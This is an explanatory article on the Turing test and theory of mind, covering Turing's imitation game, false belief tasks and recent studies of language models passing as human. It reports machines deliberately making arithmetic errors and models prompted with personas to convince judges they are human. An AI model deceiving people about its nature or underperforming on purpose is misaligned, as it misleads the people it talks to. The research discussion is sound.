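# The Turing test and theory of mind

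## What are the Turing test and theory of mind?

The Turing test assesses whether a machine can hold a typed conversation so well that a person cannot tell it from a human. The British mathematician Alan Turing proposed it in 1950. Language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large amounts of it, now pass common versions of the test. Theory of mind is the capacity to attribute mental states such as beliefs, desires and intentions to others, and to use them to explain and predict what others do. For example, someone uses theory of mind when they see a neighbour pat their coat pockets at the front door and conclude that the neighbour thinks the keys are in there.

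The two ideas come from different fields, and Turing never connected them. Others have connected them because conversation seems to require some understanding of what the other person knows and wants. A machine that converses like a person might therefore seem to have that understanding too.

### The imitation game

In *Computing Machinery and Intelligence*, Turing (1950) began with the question "Can machines think?" He chose not to answer it by defining "machine" and "think", because he thought definitions based on ordinary usage would reduce the question to something like an opinion poll. He replaced it with a question about a game he called the imitation game.

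At first the game has only people in it: a man (A), a woman (B) and a judge (C) of either sex, whom Turing called the interrogator. The judge sits in a separate room and knows the other two only as X and Y. They exchange questions and answers as text, ideally over a teleprinter, so that tone of voice cannot help the judge. The man tries to make the judge choose wrongly, and he may lie. In Turing's example, he answers a question about his hair by describing a fashionable woman's cut. The woman tries to help the judge. Turing thought her best strategy was probably to tell the truth, though she gains nothing by insisting that she is the woman, since the man can type the same thing. At the end the judge must say which of X and Y is the man and which is the woman.

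Then a machine takes the man's place, and Turing asks whether the judge will decide wrongly as often as with the man. Later in the paper he puts a man in seat B, and most readers have understood the finished test as one in which the judge has to tell a hidden machine from a hidden human of either sex.

The philosopher Jack Copeland, in his introduction to Turing's paper, argues that the opening game between the man and the woman is part of the scoring. Temtsin, Kaber and colleagues (2026) follow him in *A Rigorous Turing Test* and play both games. On this reading, if judges mistake the man for the woman in four games out of ten, the machine passes if they mistake it for the human in at least four out of ten. Many other experimenters compare the machine with a coin toss instead, which can be a harder or an easier standard depending on how good men are at the original game.

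The text channel separates intellectual abilities from physical ones. Turing did not want to penalise a machine for its looks, or a man for losing a race against an aeroplane. The machine is also free to deceive. In one of Turing's example exchanges, the judge asks for the sum of 34957 and 70764, and the witness pauses for about thirty seconds before answering 105621, which is 100 too low. Turing later says that a machine playing the game would make arithmetical mistakes on purpose, because perfect accuracy would give it away.

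Turing did not say how long a game should last or how many games a machine must play. He predicted that in about fifty years computers would play so well that an average judge would have no more than a 70% chance of a correct identification after five minutes of questioning. People often quote these two figures as the rules of the test, but they are only part of his forecast. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Turing Test* treats both numbers as adjustable, so the test could still be a good one even if the forecast was badly wrong.

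Turing described the game on two other occasions. In 1948 he sketched a chess version at the end of a report for Britain's National Physical Laboratory. *Turing's First Imitation Game* (Temtsin and Bartneck, 2026) quotes the passage in full. A rather poor chess player, C, plays an opponent in another room. The opponent is either a second poor player or a "paper machine", a set of written rules that a human operator works through by hand. Turing thought C might find it quite difficult to tell which, and said he had done a less ideal form of this experiment.

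Turing described the other version in a BBC radio discussion in January 1952, *Can Automatic Calculating Machines Be Said To Think?* A jury replaces the lone judge and questions one witness at a time. It has to do this quite a number of times, and sometimes the witness really is a man. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science explains that without those men, jurors afraid of the embarrassment of being fooled could answer "machine" every time. Turing also wanted jurors who were not experts on machines. They could ask anything, and the philosopher Diane Proudfoot writes in IEEE Spectrum's *What Turing Himself Said About the Imitation Game* that he allowed the machine "all sorts of tricks" in reply.

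In the 1950 game, the judge can compare a human's and a machine's answers to the same question, whereas a juror in the 1952 version has only one witness and a general idea of how people talk.

### What Turing offered the game as a test of

Turing called success in the game a "criterion for 'thinking'", but said on the radio in 1952 that he did not mean it as a definition. His 1950 paper already implies this. In it he notes that a man who tried to pass as a computer would fail at once because his arithmetic would be slow and inaccurate. He concedes that a machine might likewise fail because it does something that deserves to be called thinking but is very unlike what people do. On his view, doing well is enough to show that a machine thinks, but a machine can think without doing well. Copeland compares this to spontaneous breathing, which is enough to show that someone is alive, although a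 patient on a ventilator is alive too.

Turing's readers disagree about why playing the game well should be enough to count as thinking. Behaviourists answer that thinking is nothing more than behaving as a thinker does. Turing's own defence was more practical. He pointed out that without the second witness, the game is an oral examination, which teachers already use to find out whether a pupil understands something or has learnt it "parrot fashion".

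Turing's paper does not mention theory of mind, a term psychologists did not have until 1978. One of his examples comes close to the subject. In his imaginary oral examination, the judge asks a witness who has written a sonnet whether "a winter's day" would do as well as "a summer's day". The witness replies that nobody wants to be compared to a winter's day. When the judge presses the point by bringing up Christmas, the witness answers, "I don't think you're serious." The first reply is about what people want, and the second is about what the judge means. Turing offered the exchange as a sign that the witness understands its sonnet, but he did not remark that the witness also appears to understand the judge.

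### Theory of mind and mentalising

The term "theory of mind" comes from David Premack and Guy Woodruff, two psychologists who worked with chimpanzees. Premack and Woodruff (1978) wrote that an individual has a theory of mind if it attributes mental states to itself and to others, and asked whether an ape does so. They called it a "theory" because beliefs and intentions cannot be observed directly, and because attributing them makes it possible to predict what others will do. Physicists similarly use particles that they know only by their effects to make predictions.

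Premack and Woodruff's list of mental states included purpose, which they thought people attribute most widely, along with knowing, believing, guessing, doubting and pretending. Attributions can also nest, as when Harry doubts that Mary knows that John thinks he will win. They judged that most people become uncomfortable after about four such levels.

Mentalising is the exercise of this capacity, working out what somebody else thinks, wants or feels. Researchers use the field's terms inconsistently. In *Defining key concepts for mental state attribution*, Quesque, Apperly and colleagues (2024) asked a panel of 45 researchers to agree on terms, and 66% of them used "mentalising" and "theory of mind" as strict synonyms. The panel recommended "mentalising" for the general ability and "theory of mind" for one way of exercising it, which is to draw on everyday psychological knowledge, such as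 the knowledge that mental states differ from one person to the next. Most work on language models has kept the older, broader sense of "theory of mind", which covers the capacity however a person or machine acquires it.

That choice of definition matters because, in the narrow sense, a machine that reliably worked out what people believe by a method very different from humans' own would be mentalising without a theory of mind.

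### Sally and Anne

The standard test for theory of mind is the false belief task. Its best-known form is a story about two girls, Sally and Anne, which the psychologist Simon Baron-Cohen and colleagues used with children in 1985. In one recent version, Sally puts her sandwich on the table and leaves the room. While she is away, Anne moves the sandwich under the couch. When Sally comes back, the experimenter asks where the sandwich is and where Sally will look for it.

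The right answers are "under the couch" and "on the table". A child who answers "under the couch" to both has followed the story but treats Sally as if she knew what the child knows. To get both right, the child has to distinguish the facts from what Sally believes, and to see that Sally will act on her belief.

The task works only if the belief is false. Suppose Sally had stayed and watched Anne move the sandwich. She would then look under the couch, so a child who thinks about Sally's beliefs and a child who simply reports where the sandwich is would both correctly answer "under the couch." The two children give different answers only when Sally is mistaken. Other versions of the task also rely on a false belief. For example, a character sees a closed bag labeled "chocolate" that has popcorn inside, and the child has to say what the character thinks the bag contains.

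Researchers take a correct answer to show that the child can attribute a false belief, and many take that as strong evidence of theory of mind. Both inferences need further support. *Diagnosing the Explicit-to-Applied Theory of Mind Gap in LLMs* (2026) cites two conditions that the psychologists François Quesque and Yves Rossetti set in 2020 for any valid task. The task must require the test-taker to separate someone else's mental state from their own knowledge, and it must rule out simpler explanations of a correct answer, such as learned association or keyword matching. The story of Sally and Anne meets the first condition by design, but whether it meets the second depends on who is answering. A young child hearing the story for the first time has no learned answer to repeat, whereas a language model may have been trained on many similar texts, and perhaps on the story itself.

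### Same answers, same method

Jennifer Hu, Felix Sosa and Tomer Ullman, cognitive scientists at Harvard, think that much of the dispute over whether language models have theory of mind comes from a failure to say what having it would mean. In *Re-evaluating Theory of Mind evaluation in large language models* (2025), they describe mental state attribution as a mapping. A person observes an action A and uses some method f to infer a mental state M that would explain it, so M = f(A). A machine given the same A uses its own method f′ to make its own attribution, M′ = f′(A).

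Behaviour matching (M = M′) means that the machine gives the answers that people give. Computation matching (f = f′) means that it reaches them by the same kind of process. Here f must stand for a procedure, because in ordinary mathematics two functions that agree on every input are the same function, and the two kinds of matching would then be the same.

Hu and colleagues illustrate the point with multiplication. One program might work out each product by the method people learn at school, and another might look it up in a stored table. Both print 56 for seven times eight. The difference matters only to someone who wants to know whether a program has learned to multiply the way people do, not to someone who just wants correct products.

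A machine that uses the same procedure as people will give the same answers, apart from slips, but a machine that gives the same answers may not use the same procedure. Hu and colleagues illustrate this with a robot that passes the mirror test, which psychologists have long used to test for self-recognition. They put a red dot on the forehead of a child or an animal and place it before a mirror. If it reaches for its own forehead and not for the reflection, they conclude that it recognises itself. In the robot example, an engineer hears of the test and programs a robot to move its arm to its forehead whenever a red dot is in view. The robot passes, and the engineer announces that either the robot recognises itself or the mirror test was never a valid test of people.

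Neither conclusion follows. The robot has passed "in an uninteresting way", as Hu and colleagues put it, and we can still believe that children pass some other way. The mirror test was informative about children because nobody had built them to pass it. The robot would also raise its arm if someone put a red dot on the wall. It matched the child's behaviour in the one situation the test covers, but testing a wider range of situations would show the difference between them.

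It is hard to check whether a model infers mental states by the same computation as people, partly because psychologists disagree about what that computation is in people. On the classical account, people hold a rough theory of how beliefs and desires lead to actions, and use it to infer the mental state that probably caused an action they see. Others think people imagine themselves in the other person's position and note what they would decide, or perceive mental states fairly directly from visible cues. A claim that a model "has theory of mind" can therefore mean that its answers match ours, that it uses the same method as we do, whatever that method is, or that both methods are theories in the classical sense. The last claim is the strongest and the least often tested.

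### Two questions in one

Whether the Turing test measures theory of mind involves two questions. The first is whether passing requires mentalising, or whether a witness could keep fooling judges over many games without ever working out what anybody thinks or wants. The second is how confident an observer should be that a machine mentalises once it has passed.

If passing the Turing test requires mentalising, then a pass shows mentalising. Even if passing doesn't require it, a pass could still be good evidence of it. A wet pavement is usually a good reason to think it has rained, even though street-cleaning lorries also wet pavements, and how good a reason depends on how common the lorries are. Similarly, the strength of a pass as evidence depends on what else could have produced it, such as a credulous judge, a short conversation or a clever program. Whether passing requires mentalising,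 and how strongly a pass supports it, may also differ between five minutes with a casual judge and an hour with a determined one.

"Mentalising" is ambiguous too. It could mean giving the answers that people give, which a judge can test directly by asking more questions, and more varied ones. It could also mean reaching those answers as people do. A transcript gives only indirect evidence of that, so someone may have to examine how the machine works.

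## Why might passing as human require modelling the judge's mind?

A witness in the imitation game has to keep up a conversation, and it has to leave the judge believing that it is human. People use theory of mind to do both. The case for thinking that a machine must do so too runs like this:

1. To hold an ordinary conversation, a speaker must work out what the other person means, which is often more than their words say, and must keep track of what the two of them both know.
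2. What people mean depends on what they intend, and what two people both know depends on what each believes about the other. Working these things out is therefore mentalising.
3. A witness must also make the judge believe that it is human while the judge looks for evidence that it isn't. To manage this reliably, it must anticipate what the judge will take as the sign of a machine.
4. Anticipating that means attributing expectations to the judge, which is mentalising too.
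5. A witness that passes many games, against judges who can ask anything, does all of this reliably.

So a witness that passes in this way mentalises.

Hu and colleagues make the same inference more briefly. Psychologists have linked theory of mind in people to many abilities, including working out what a speaker is referring to, understanding non-literal language and cooperating. Hu and colleagues write that it therefore seems reasonable to expect theory of mind in any agent that can socialise at a human level. Most of the dispute is about the word "must" in premises 1 and 3.

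### What speakers leave unsaid

The philosopher Paul Grice explained why understanding a speaker takes more than knowing the language. In one of his examples, a driver beside a stranded car says "I am out of petrol", and a passer-by answers "There is a garage round the corner." The passer-by has not said that the garage is open. But the driver assumes that the passer-by is trying to help, sees that the remark would be no help if the garage were shut, and concludes that the passer-by thinks it is open. Grice called a meaning that a speaker conveys in this way, without stating it, an implicature. The driver works it out by reasoning about the passer-by's beliefs and intentions.

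The psychologist Herbert Clark studied common ground, the other half of the first premise. A neighbour who asks "Is she any better?" relies on both people knowing who has been ill, and on each knowing that the other knows. Strictly, the neighbour must also know that the listener knows that the neighbour knows, and so on without end. In 1981 Clark and Catherine Marshall pointed out that nobody has time for all these checks. They suggested that people instead treat as shared whatever both of them have seen, whatever has come up in the conversation, and whatever everyone in their community knows.

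These shortcuts make the first premise less secure. A chat program receives the whole conversation as input each time it replies, and a language model learns much general knowledge in training. Two strangers who type to each other for five minutes share little else. A witness could therefore do fairly well using the transcript and general knowledge, without separately tracking what the judge believes.

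### Making the judge believe something

Turing expected a machine to get sums wrong "in a manner calculated to confuse the interrogator". The wrong sum in his sample exchange is 100 too low, which is what a person gets by forgetting to carry a one into the hundreds column. Few judges would take an answer of 12 for a human slip. To choose a wrong answer that will deceive the judge, a witness seems to need some idea of what the judge expects from people and from machines.

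However, Turing also assumed that the machine's best strategy is to give the answers a man would naturally give, and he declined to go into the theory of the game. On that assumption, the machine does not need to work out which answers would give it away. It can copy the way people do arithmetic, including their mistakes, and deceive the judge without planning to. A good copy of a person would still adapt to whoever was asking, because people do, but in that case the argument from deception adds nothing to the argument from conversation.

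Answering naturally does not always work, though. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) recounts Patrick Hayes and Kenneth Ford's 1995 objection that judges' rules of thumb sometimes mislead them, so that even a human can fail the test. How a judge interprets an answer may also depend on what the judge suspects. Speranza's *Turing and Grice on rationality* (2015) describes an experiment by Ayse Saygin with transcripts from the Loebner Prize, a yearly Turing test contest. Saygin studied breaches of Grice's rules for cooperative talk, such as the rule that a reply should be relevant. People who knew that computers were involved responded significantly differently from people who did not. A witness that could sense how suspicious its judge was might therefore do better than one that treated every judge alike, though a witness might pass without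 this ability.

### An invented exchange

The following exchange is fictional and only illustrates the argument. A judge types to two hidden witnesses separately, and we follow one of them. We first assume that this witness models the judge's mind, and then that it has only a good casual style and stock replies.

The judge opens with "hi, how's your morning going?" A witness that models the judge's mind infers that the judge cares little about its morning and is watching for a reply that is too polite or too complete, so it types "slow, and the heating's broken". A witness that uses stock replies would give much the same complaint, because people answer the question that way in casual chat.

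The judge next writes "just back from the dentist so forgive my typos". A numb mouth doesn't affect typing. The mentalising witness assumes the judge knows this, takes the remark as a joke or a small trap, and answers "didn't know you typed with your teeth". A witness that gives the stock reply, "ouch, hope it wasn't too bad", misses the joke, but so would plenty of people, so the judge learns little from it.

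Suppose the judge asks for 17 times 23. A witness that models the judge's mind infers that the judge doesn't need the answer and is testing how quickly and exactly it responds, so it types "400ish? not doing that in my head". A witness that doesn't model the judge's mind needs only a rule for dodging arithmetic to give the same reply.

A judge might write, "The other one got it straight away." This is literally a remark about the other player, but a witness that models the judge's mind would read it as a hint that the judge now suspects that player, or as a bluff to see whether the witness gets nervous. A light answer suits both readings, so the witness types "good for them", though it could also give that stock reply without modelling the judge.

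Finally the judge writes: "I made up the dentist, by the way, but I haven't told the other one. If I say to you both that I'm having soup for lunch, what will each of you think?" The mentalising witness has to distinguish what is true, what it knows, and what the other witness still believes. It answers, "they'll think your mouth hurts, I'll think you like soup". The stock reply to a confession, "ha, you liar", fits the first sentence but doesn't answer the question. Nobody could have prepared the right answer, because it depends on what the judge has told each witness in this conversation.

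The soup question is a false belief task that the judge built from the conversation itself. Before asking it, the judge had almost no evidence about whether the witness was a human or a machine, and another hour of messages like the first four would have helped very little.

### The oral examination and the polite convention

Turing uses the same method of following up an answer in his defence of the test. The neurosurgeon Geoffrey Jefferson had said in a 1949 lecture that no machine would equal a brain until it could write a sonnet because of "thoughts and emotions felt", and know that it had written it. Turing called this the argument from consciousness and gave two replies.

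Turing first took the objection to its extreme. If the only way to be sure that a machine thinks is to be the machine, then the only way to be sure that another person thinks is to be that person. Instead of arguing endlessly about whether other people think, he wrote, "it is usual to have the polite convention that everyone thinks." In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's interpretation, he wanted agreement only that we might have as much reason to suppose that machines think as that other people do.

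The convention also covers mentalising, since we observe only what a friend says and does, not the friend's inferences about other people. But we have other reasons to think our friends mentalise. They have brains like ours and grew up among people as we did, and each of us knows from our own case that our replies often depend on what we think the other person means. These reasons don't apply to a machine that produces the same conversation, so an observer can accept the convention for people and still ask for more evidence from a machine.

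Turing's other reply was the oral examination, or *viva voce*, about the sonnet, in which each question responds to the previous answer. When the witness objects that "a spring day" wouldn't scan, the examiner offers "a winter's day", which does, so the witness needs a different objection. Jefferson had dismissed the signalling of emotion as "an easy contrivance". Turing took that phrase to mean devices such as a recording of a sonnet that could be switched on, and did not think Jefferson would apply it to answers this "satisfactory and sustained".

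An oral examination exposes parrot-fashion learning because a few follow-up questions usually go beyond what a pupil has memorised. A language model's training text is vastly larger than anything a pupil could learn by heart, and very probably includes Turing's sonnet dialogue. The method still works on a language model, but the examiner has to go further to reach a question with no close precedent in that text, as the judge did with the soup.

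### Dennett's great city

Turing showed how a judge might probe, but not why success in conversation should be evidence of anything else. The philosopher Daniel Dennett gave a reason in *Can Machines Think?* (2004, first published in 1985). He argued that people misjudge the size of the task "by orders of magnitude", and that nothing could win the unrestricted game without being able to do indefinitely many other intelligent things. He called this second claim the quick-probe assumption.

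Dennett compared the Turing test to a test for great cities. A city passes if, on a randomly chosen day, a visitor can hear a symphony orchestra, see a Rembrandt, watch a professional sports match and eat a particular French fish dish for lunch. These four things don't make a city great, but a city that has them all will almost certainly have much more besides. Similarly, a judge who is free to ask about anything can ask about jokes, lies, misunderstandings and hurt feelings, and a witness that handles all of these would presumably handle them outside the test too. Dennett was writing about intelligence in general, but his argument applies easily to theory of mind because so much of human conversation is about what people think and want.

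*Turing's Brainchild*, Dennett's later introduction to Turing's paper, rejects the common behaviourist reading of the test, on which thinking is just talking well. Dennett wrote that whatever thinking is, we should be able to observe it "unmistakably if indirectly" through its effects.

Dennett also saw that a small town could pass the city test by hiring some musicians, a few athletes and a chef, and renting a cheap Rembrandt. It would then have the four things on the list and nothing else. In 1985 hardly anybody was building machines to pass for human across every topic. Companies now train language models on enormous amounts of human conversation, which makes this kind of preparation a more pressing worry. Dennett's best answer is that an unrestricted test has no list to prepare for, but that is true only as long as judges use their freedom to ask about anything. If a judge asks every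 witness about its morning and its hobbies, developers can prepare for those questions.

### Skilled judges and short chats

Firschein (1986), in *Turing Tests*, a message to an online AI discussion group, summarised Dennett's defence of the unrestricted test. Dennett concluded that it is "plenty strong if well used", but that weakened versions of it are everywhere. He also thought it unlikely that any computer would ever pass. Language models have since passed common versions, so either he overrated the difficulty, or those versions are weakened ones, or both.

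The length of a test matters because one good performance is weak evidence of a general ability. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, points out that a machine typing at random has some minute chance of producing sensible replies throughout, whereas an observer wants to establish a capacity to reply sensibly to whatever comes. More turns and more games make luck and stock replies less plausible explanations for success. Suppose, with made-up figures, that a witness without theory of mind has a 95% chance of getting through any one turn undetected, and that turns are independent. It then goes undetected for eight turns about 66% of the time (0.95⁸) and for sixty turns about 5% of the time (0.95⁶⁰). A judge whose questions cut its chance per turn to 70% would catch it about as often in eight turns as the first judge would in sixty.

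A skilled judge can make up for a short test, and a long test can partly make up for an unskilled judge, but a short test with unskilled judges has neither advantage. The Stanford Encyclopedia accepts that a cleverly designed but quite unintelligent program might fool almost anyone for five minutes. It also stresses that Turing's judge knows one of the players is a machine, and that the machine has to succeed over many trials. In its view, a program that did so would give us at least a *prima facie* reason to credit it with intelligence.

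Dennett later contrasted "friendly conversation" with "aggressive probing", and Rapaport's *Has AI Succeeded?* (2026) applies the contrast to language models. A credulous judge who has a friendly chat with a model will take it as intelligent, while an incredulous expert who probes for missing abilities will not. Hayes and Ford argued that when a machine passes, we cannot tell whether it is intelligent or the judge just failed to ask informative questions. This is a serious problem when we have only the verdict, but less so when the transcript survives, because readers can check whether the judge asked anything like the soup question.

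Making a Turing test harder does not necessarily make it a better test of theory of mind. French (2000) argued in *Peeking behind the screen* that a rigorous judge could expose any computer that had not experienced the world as humans do. The judge would ask "subcognitive" questions, which probe associations that people build up over a lifetime without noticing. French's best-known example asks how good a name "Flugblogs" would be for a breakfast cereal. He claimed that such questions could reveal even physical differences between the players. But a machine could understand what the judge is thinking and still give odd answers about cereal names. Failing for that reason would not show whether it had a theory of mind, so judges who want to test mentalising have to ask questions that depend on it.

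### What people use and what a machine would need

Even if the test has expert judges and no time limit, as Dennett wanted, the argument has a gap. The research behind its first premise shows that people normally use theory of mind when they converse, but the premise is that any speaker must. Similarly, studying pedestrians could show that people find their way across a city by remembering streets and landmarks, but not that this is the only way to do it, since a satnav uses satellite signals and a stored map.

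Passing as human does not logically require modelling the judge's mind, since Ned Block's imaginary machine, which looks up a stored reply to everything a judge could type, would pass without working anything out. Such a machine is far too large to build, so a defender can still make the weaker claim that no machine anyone could build would pass a demanding test without modelling the judge's mind. This is an empirical claim, and the invented exchange gives it some support, because a store of replies failed as soon as the answer depended on who knew what.

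Instead of relying on stock replies, a program could learn to predict human text. People mentalise when they write down conversations, stories and arguments, and what they write reflects this. From such text, the program might learn that somebody who missed the news goes on acting on what they believed before. It could then answer the soup question correctly, in a conversation unlike any it had met. If it could do this only when the wording resembled familiar stories, it would be closer to the witness with stock replies. If it could do it for any belief, however the judge raised the subject, it would be hard to say what it lacked, except perhaps that it reached its answers differently from us.

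## What do judges test for, and how do machines pass?

A judge in a Turing test can ask anything, including probing questions like the one about soup. Researchers usually keep the transcripts and ask judges to explain their verdicts, so we can check what judges actually ask and what persuades them.

The best-known evidence comes from *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test* (Jones and Bergen, 2026), in which people played the three-party game with a five-minute limit. A first version came out in 2025, and PNAS published the final one in May 2026.

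### Two chats on a split screen

The judge's screen looked like a messaging app with two conversations side by side, one with a human and one with a machine. The judge wrote first in each. Messages could be up to 300 characters long, and neither witness could see the other's conversation. After five minutes, or sooner if they were ready, judges picked the witness they thought was human, rated their confidence and typed a reason. The players were 126 psychology students at the university and 158 people from Prolific, a website where researchers hire participants. Everyone played four rounds as judge and four as witness, so the human witnesses were ordinary participants with no practice at seeming human.

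Jones and Bergen analysed 1,023 games in which the median conversation had eight messages, so a typical judge saw about four replies from each witness before deciding.

The four machines were GPT-4.5 and GPT-4o, which are language models from OpenAI, LLaMa-3.1-405B, a language model from Meta, and ELIZA, a 1960s chatbot that builds its replies from simple rules. ELIZA served as a check on the judges. If they were bored or guessing, they would pick even ELIZA as the human about half the time, and a 50% win rate for a better machine would be weak evidence that it seemed human.

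Jones and Bergen gave the language models a prompt (written instructions) before play. In the basic version, they told the model it was about to take part in a Turing test and had to convince the judge it was human. They also supplied recent news, the rules the human players had read, and things the other players would know, such as how much the Prolific study paid. In the persona version, they added an instruction to play an introverted 19-year-old who knows internet culture, uses slang and answers mostly in under five words.

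The table gives each machine's win rate. The last column comes from a later experiment with longer games.

| Witness | Students, 5 min | Prolific, 5 min | Both groups, 5 min | Prolific, 15 min |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5 with persona | 69% | 76% | 73% | – |
| GPT-5 with persona | – | – | – | 59% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B with persona | 45% | 65% | 56% | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1-405B, basic prompt | 26% | 47% | 38% | – |
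| GPT-4.5, basic prompt | 28% | 42% | 36% | – |
| ELIZA | 18% | 27% | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, basic prompt | 17% | 25% | 21% | – |

Jones and Bergen count a machine as passing if its win rate is not significantly below 50%. With the persona, both newer models passed, and judges picked GPT-4.5 over the real person in nearly three games out of four. With the basic prompt, both failed with student judges but passed with Prolific judges, where their win rates were below 50% but not significantly so. The choice of judges can therefore decide the result under this criterion. GPT-4o with the basic prompt did about as well as ELIZA.

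Jones and Bergen ran the game again with a fixed length of fifteen minutes, since five minutes is short. On Prolific, 205 people played 396 games, with a median of 22 messages per conversation. OpenAI had withdrawn GPT-4.5 by then, so GPT-5 took its place, with the same persona. Its win rate of 59% was only marginally above chance. LLaMa's win rate hardly changed, while ELIZA's fell, so the extra time helped judges spot the weak program but did not let them spot the strong ones. The longer experiment did not include the basic prompt, so it does not show whether GPT-5 could have passed without a persona.

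Some tests are much shorter. Imperatrice (2026) reported in October, in *Cette IA a discuté avec eux en visio*, that Tavus, a company that makes AI for video calls, ran a test in which nearly half the participants took its system for a human after one minute.

### What judges asked

Judges most often made small talk, asking about the witness's day, job or other personal details in 61% of the five-minute games. In 50% they probed social and emotional qualities with questions about opinions, feelings, humour and experiences. They asked outright whether the witness was human in 19% of games, tested its awareness of its situation, such as the weather or the game's interface, in 13%, and tested knowledge or reasoning in 12%. (A game could fall into several categories.) Turing's own sample questions about arithmetic and chess would count as knowledge and reasoning, which few judges now think will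 expose a machine.

None of these categories consists of questions about what the judge, or anyone else, believes. Questions about feelings come closest, but they are about the witness's own mind. A model can answer "what makes you nervous?" by drawing on the large amount people have written about being nervous. Jones and Bergen suggest that this is why questions about human experience were among the least effective. Questions about the weather or the interface involve common ground, but they test whether the witness knows the same facts as the judge, not whether it keeps track of what the judge knows.

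The categories are broad, so they may include some questions about beliefs. For example, "why do you think I asked that?" might have been classified as social probing. But if judges had often asked such questions, they would probably have had their own category. Jones and Bergen have published the transcripts, so readers can count them exactly.

The rules would have allowed the soup question. It is about 150 characters long, half the limit, and the conversations were private, so a judge could have told the two witnesses different things. But a judge would need one message to tell the dentist story and another to ask about it, which is half the messages a typical judge sent to each witness.

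Judges were right most often when they did something odd, such as hitting random keys, typing nonsense or trying a "jailbreak", a message meant to make a model abandon its instructions. Few judges tried this, and Jones and Bergen can't tell whether the odd messages helped or the judges who sent them were more skilful. Nonsense is a weak test of mentalising. A person who receives random letters usually wonders what the sender is up to, but "??" is a normal human reply that needs no theory about the sender.

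The students did better than the Prolific judges. They asked more logic and maths questions, but they were also more accurate with almost every other strategy. This may be because they shared a campus with the human witness and could ask about lunch spots or local slang. But they still picked GPT-4.5 with the persona as the human, over a fellow student, more than two-thirds of the time.

### What convinced them

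Judges most often cited linguistic style as the reason for their verdict (27%). One mentioned a typo, and another thought a witness used more "humanly" language. The next most common reason was the flow of the interaction (23%). Judges complained that a witness kept avoiding questions, or said that one conversation had gone more smoothly. Many could give no reason beyond a feeling.

When judges complain about dodged questions, they are at least judging how one speaker treats another. Someone who understands what a questioner wants will normally answer. But evasiveness is weak evidence that a speaker lacks theory of mind, because shy or bored people also dodge questions, and the persona was shy and rather bored.

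Judges who reached the right verdict tended to rely on how directly witnesses handled questions and on what the witnesses did not know. One judge correctly chose a witness as the human because it had made an error. A machine today has to fake the arithmetic mistakes that Turing expected, and also ignorance of most of what it has learned, from medieval history to the rules of cricket.

Some judges picked ELIZA as the human because it seemed too sarcastic or rude to be an AI. They were reasoning, wrongly, about what machines are like, which differs from the ELIZA effect, the tendency to credit simple chatbots with understanding. In Jones and Bergen's account, a witness wins by matching the judge's idea of a human or, as ELIZA did by accident, by departing from the judge's idea of a machine.

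### A test that a language model failed

Temtsin and colleagues, who also played Turing's original game between a man and a woman, got a very different result. They set no time limit and ran 37 games of each kind. When GPT-4-Turbo played against a human, only one of the 37 judges mistook it for the person. Their paper, revised in August 2026, concludes that the studies reporting a pass did not follow Turing's instructions faithfully.

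GPT-4-Turbo dates from 2023 and is older than any of the language models in the San Diego games, which probably explains part of the gap. Its age can't easily explain all of it, because GPT-4-Turbo won one game in 37, or about 3%, while the San Diego judges picked ELIZA, a program from the 1960s, as the human in 23% of games. Unless GPT-4-Turbo is much easier to spot than ELIZA, Temtsin's judges must have been more careful or had more evidence because their games were unhurried.

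More time does not always help judges, however. Judges in a Finnish experiment also had no time limit and did no better than chance.

### Judges misled by colloquial Finnish

Finnish should be a hard language for a machine to pass in, because there is much less Finnish than English text to train models on, and Finnish speakers talk and chat in a colloquial form that differs markedly from the written standard. Segersven and Henttonen (2026), in *Cultural Competence in Context*, therefore preregistered the prediction that Finnish judges would beat chance. In May 2026 they tested ChatGPT 5.2, a newer model than any in the San Diego study.

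Thirty-six people each acted as judge and human respondent at the same time, in games that lasted 30 to 100 minutes. A judge typed a question, which went to a human and to the model, and then read both answers side by side. After each pair, the judge said which answer they thought was human and why. After at least three rounds, the judge gave a final verdict.

Of the 36 final verdicts, 17 were correct (47%), 16 were wrong, and 3 were so uncertain that Segersven and Henttonen counted them as undecided. The model passed by their criterion because the judges' final accuracy did not differ significantly from chance. That criterion is easier to meet in a small study, where only a large advantage for the judges would be significant. The result from these 36 games is compatible with judges who would be right about twice as often as they were wrong over a longer series, but it rules out anything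 like the near-perfect detection that Temtsin and colleagues found.

The judges' reasons explain much of the outcome. Segersven and Henttonen sorted 178 question rounds by what the judge based the decision on, and scored each basis from −1, if every verdict was wrong, to 1, if every verdict was right. Judges relied most often on signs of a personal self, such as memories, tastes and emotions (41% of rounds), and this helped slightly, with a score of 0.14. Knowledge of what AI systems can and can't do scored 0.29, but this was based on only 24 rounds and fell just short of significance. Linguistic cues, the basis for decisions in a third of the rounds, scored −0.35, which is worse than chance.

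Colloquial Finnish misled judges the most. Sixteen judges explicitly cited it as a sign of a human in 23 rounds, and they were right in 2 and wrong in 15. In one round, the judge asked what advice the respondents would give to their ten-year-old selves. One respondent said not to worry so much about what others think. The other recommended taking up exercise earlier and buying Bitcoin at 18. The judge took the first answer to be human because it was missing a comma and used a colloquial verb form, but the model had written it.

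In earlier research where people tried to pass as members of another group, linguistic cues were the most reliable way to catch impostors. Outsiders usually get a community's way of talking slightly wrong. A language model trained on the community's text may get it right while lacking everything else that normally comes with talking that way, so a rule that works well on people fails on the machine.

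Segersven and Henttonen found no category of judging based on what a respondent thinks someone else believes. Checking an answer against earlier parts of the conversation comes closest to what the soup question requires. Judges did this in 9 of the 178 rounds, and it did not improve their accuracy. The Finnish judges also could not have asked the soup question itself, because every question went to both respondents, so neither could learn something from the judge that the other did not know.

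### Judges who can't ask questions

In the largest recent study, *Turing-like tests for language and vision demonstrate a narrowing gap* (Zhang, Pavarino and colleagues, *Nature Human Behaviour*, October 2026), most judges read finished conversations. In the conversation task, one of six, pairs of agents (two humans, two machines or one of each) exchanged up to 24 messages without knowing whether their partner was human or AI. Other people then read extracts and labelled each speaker as human or AI.

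Readers correctly labelled the humans 66% of the time and the machines 47% of the time, so they took the machines for human slightly more often than not. Longer conversations helped them only a little. A group of 33 AI experts was better at recognising machine answers.

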